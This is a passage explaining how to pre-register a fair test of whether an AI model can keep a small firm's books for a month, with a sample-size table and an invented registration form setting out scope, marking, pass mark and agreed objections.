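The month of bookkeeping that Ann and Ben considered would make a good test if they settled the details in advance, such as how many firms to include. Suppose they want to distinguish a model that succeeds with 90% of firms from one that succeeds with 70%, and set the pass mark at 80%.

| Number of firms | Pass mark | Chance that the 90% model passes | Chance that the 70% model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
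|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | 2.4 |
| 60 | 48 | 99% | 6% | 17.5 |

With 10 firms, a pass would be weak evidence even if nobody could find a flaw in the test. The form below uses 60 firms, and all its details are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can keep a small British firm's books for a month without a serious mistake. |
| Scope | The work includes entering invoices, matching bank payments and preparing VAT figures. It excludes tax advice and contact with customers. |
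| Test items | The organisers pick 60 firms at random from 400 volunteers and use one month of records from each. None of the records has been online. |
| Model and date | A named public version, tested between 1 and 14 March 2027. |
| Harness | Ordinary accounting software, plus memory features that every customer can use. Nobody may write software or instructions specially for the test. |
| Attempts and budget | One attempt per firm at the highest effort setting, for at most $100. |
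| Human comparison | Sixty bookkeepers with one to two years' experience do one firm each, with the same software and instructions, in two working days. |
| Marking | Two accountants mark all 120 sets of books without knowing who produced them. A mistake is serious if it changes any monthly total by more than £100. A third accountant settles disagreements. |
| Pass mark | The model succeeds with at least 48 of the 60 firms. |
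| Analysis | The first full run counts. A crash counts as a failure unless the accounting software caused it. The organisers publish every result, including the human ones. |
| Faulty items | The accountants replace incomplete records before the test starts. If fewer than 40 bookkeepers succeed, the test is void whatever the model scored. |
| Objections both sides give up | The answers had leaked, the model had special help, or the organisers picked the best run. |
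| Objection both sides keep | Firms that volunteer may have tidier records than most. |
| What the result will mean | A pass supports the claim for firms like these, but not for accountancy in general. A failure counts against this model and set-up, but not against later ones. |
| Registration | Ann, Ben and the accountants sign the form and post it on a dated public register before the first attempt. |
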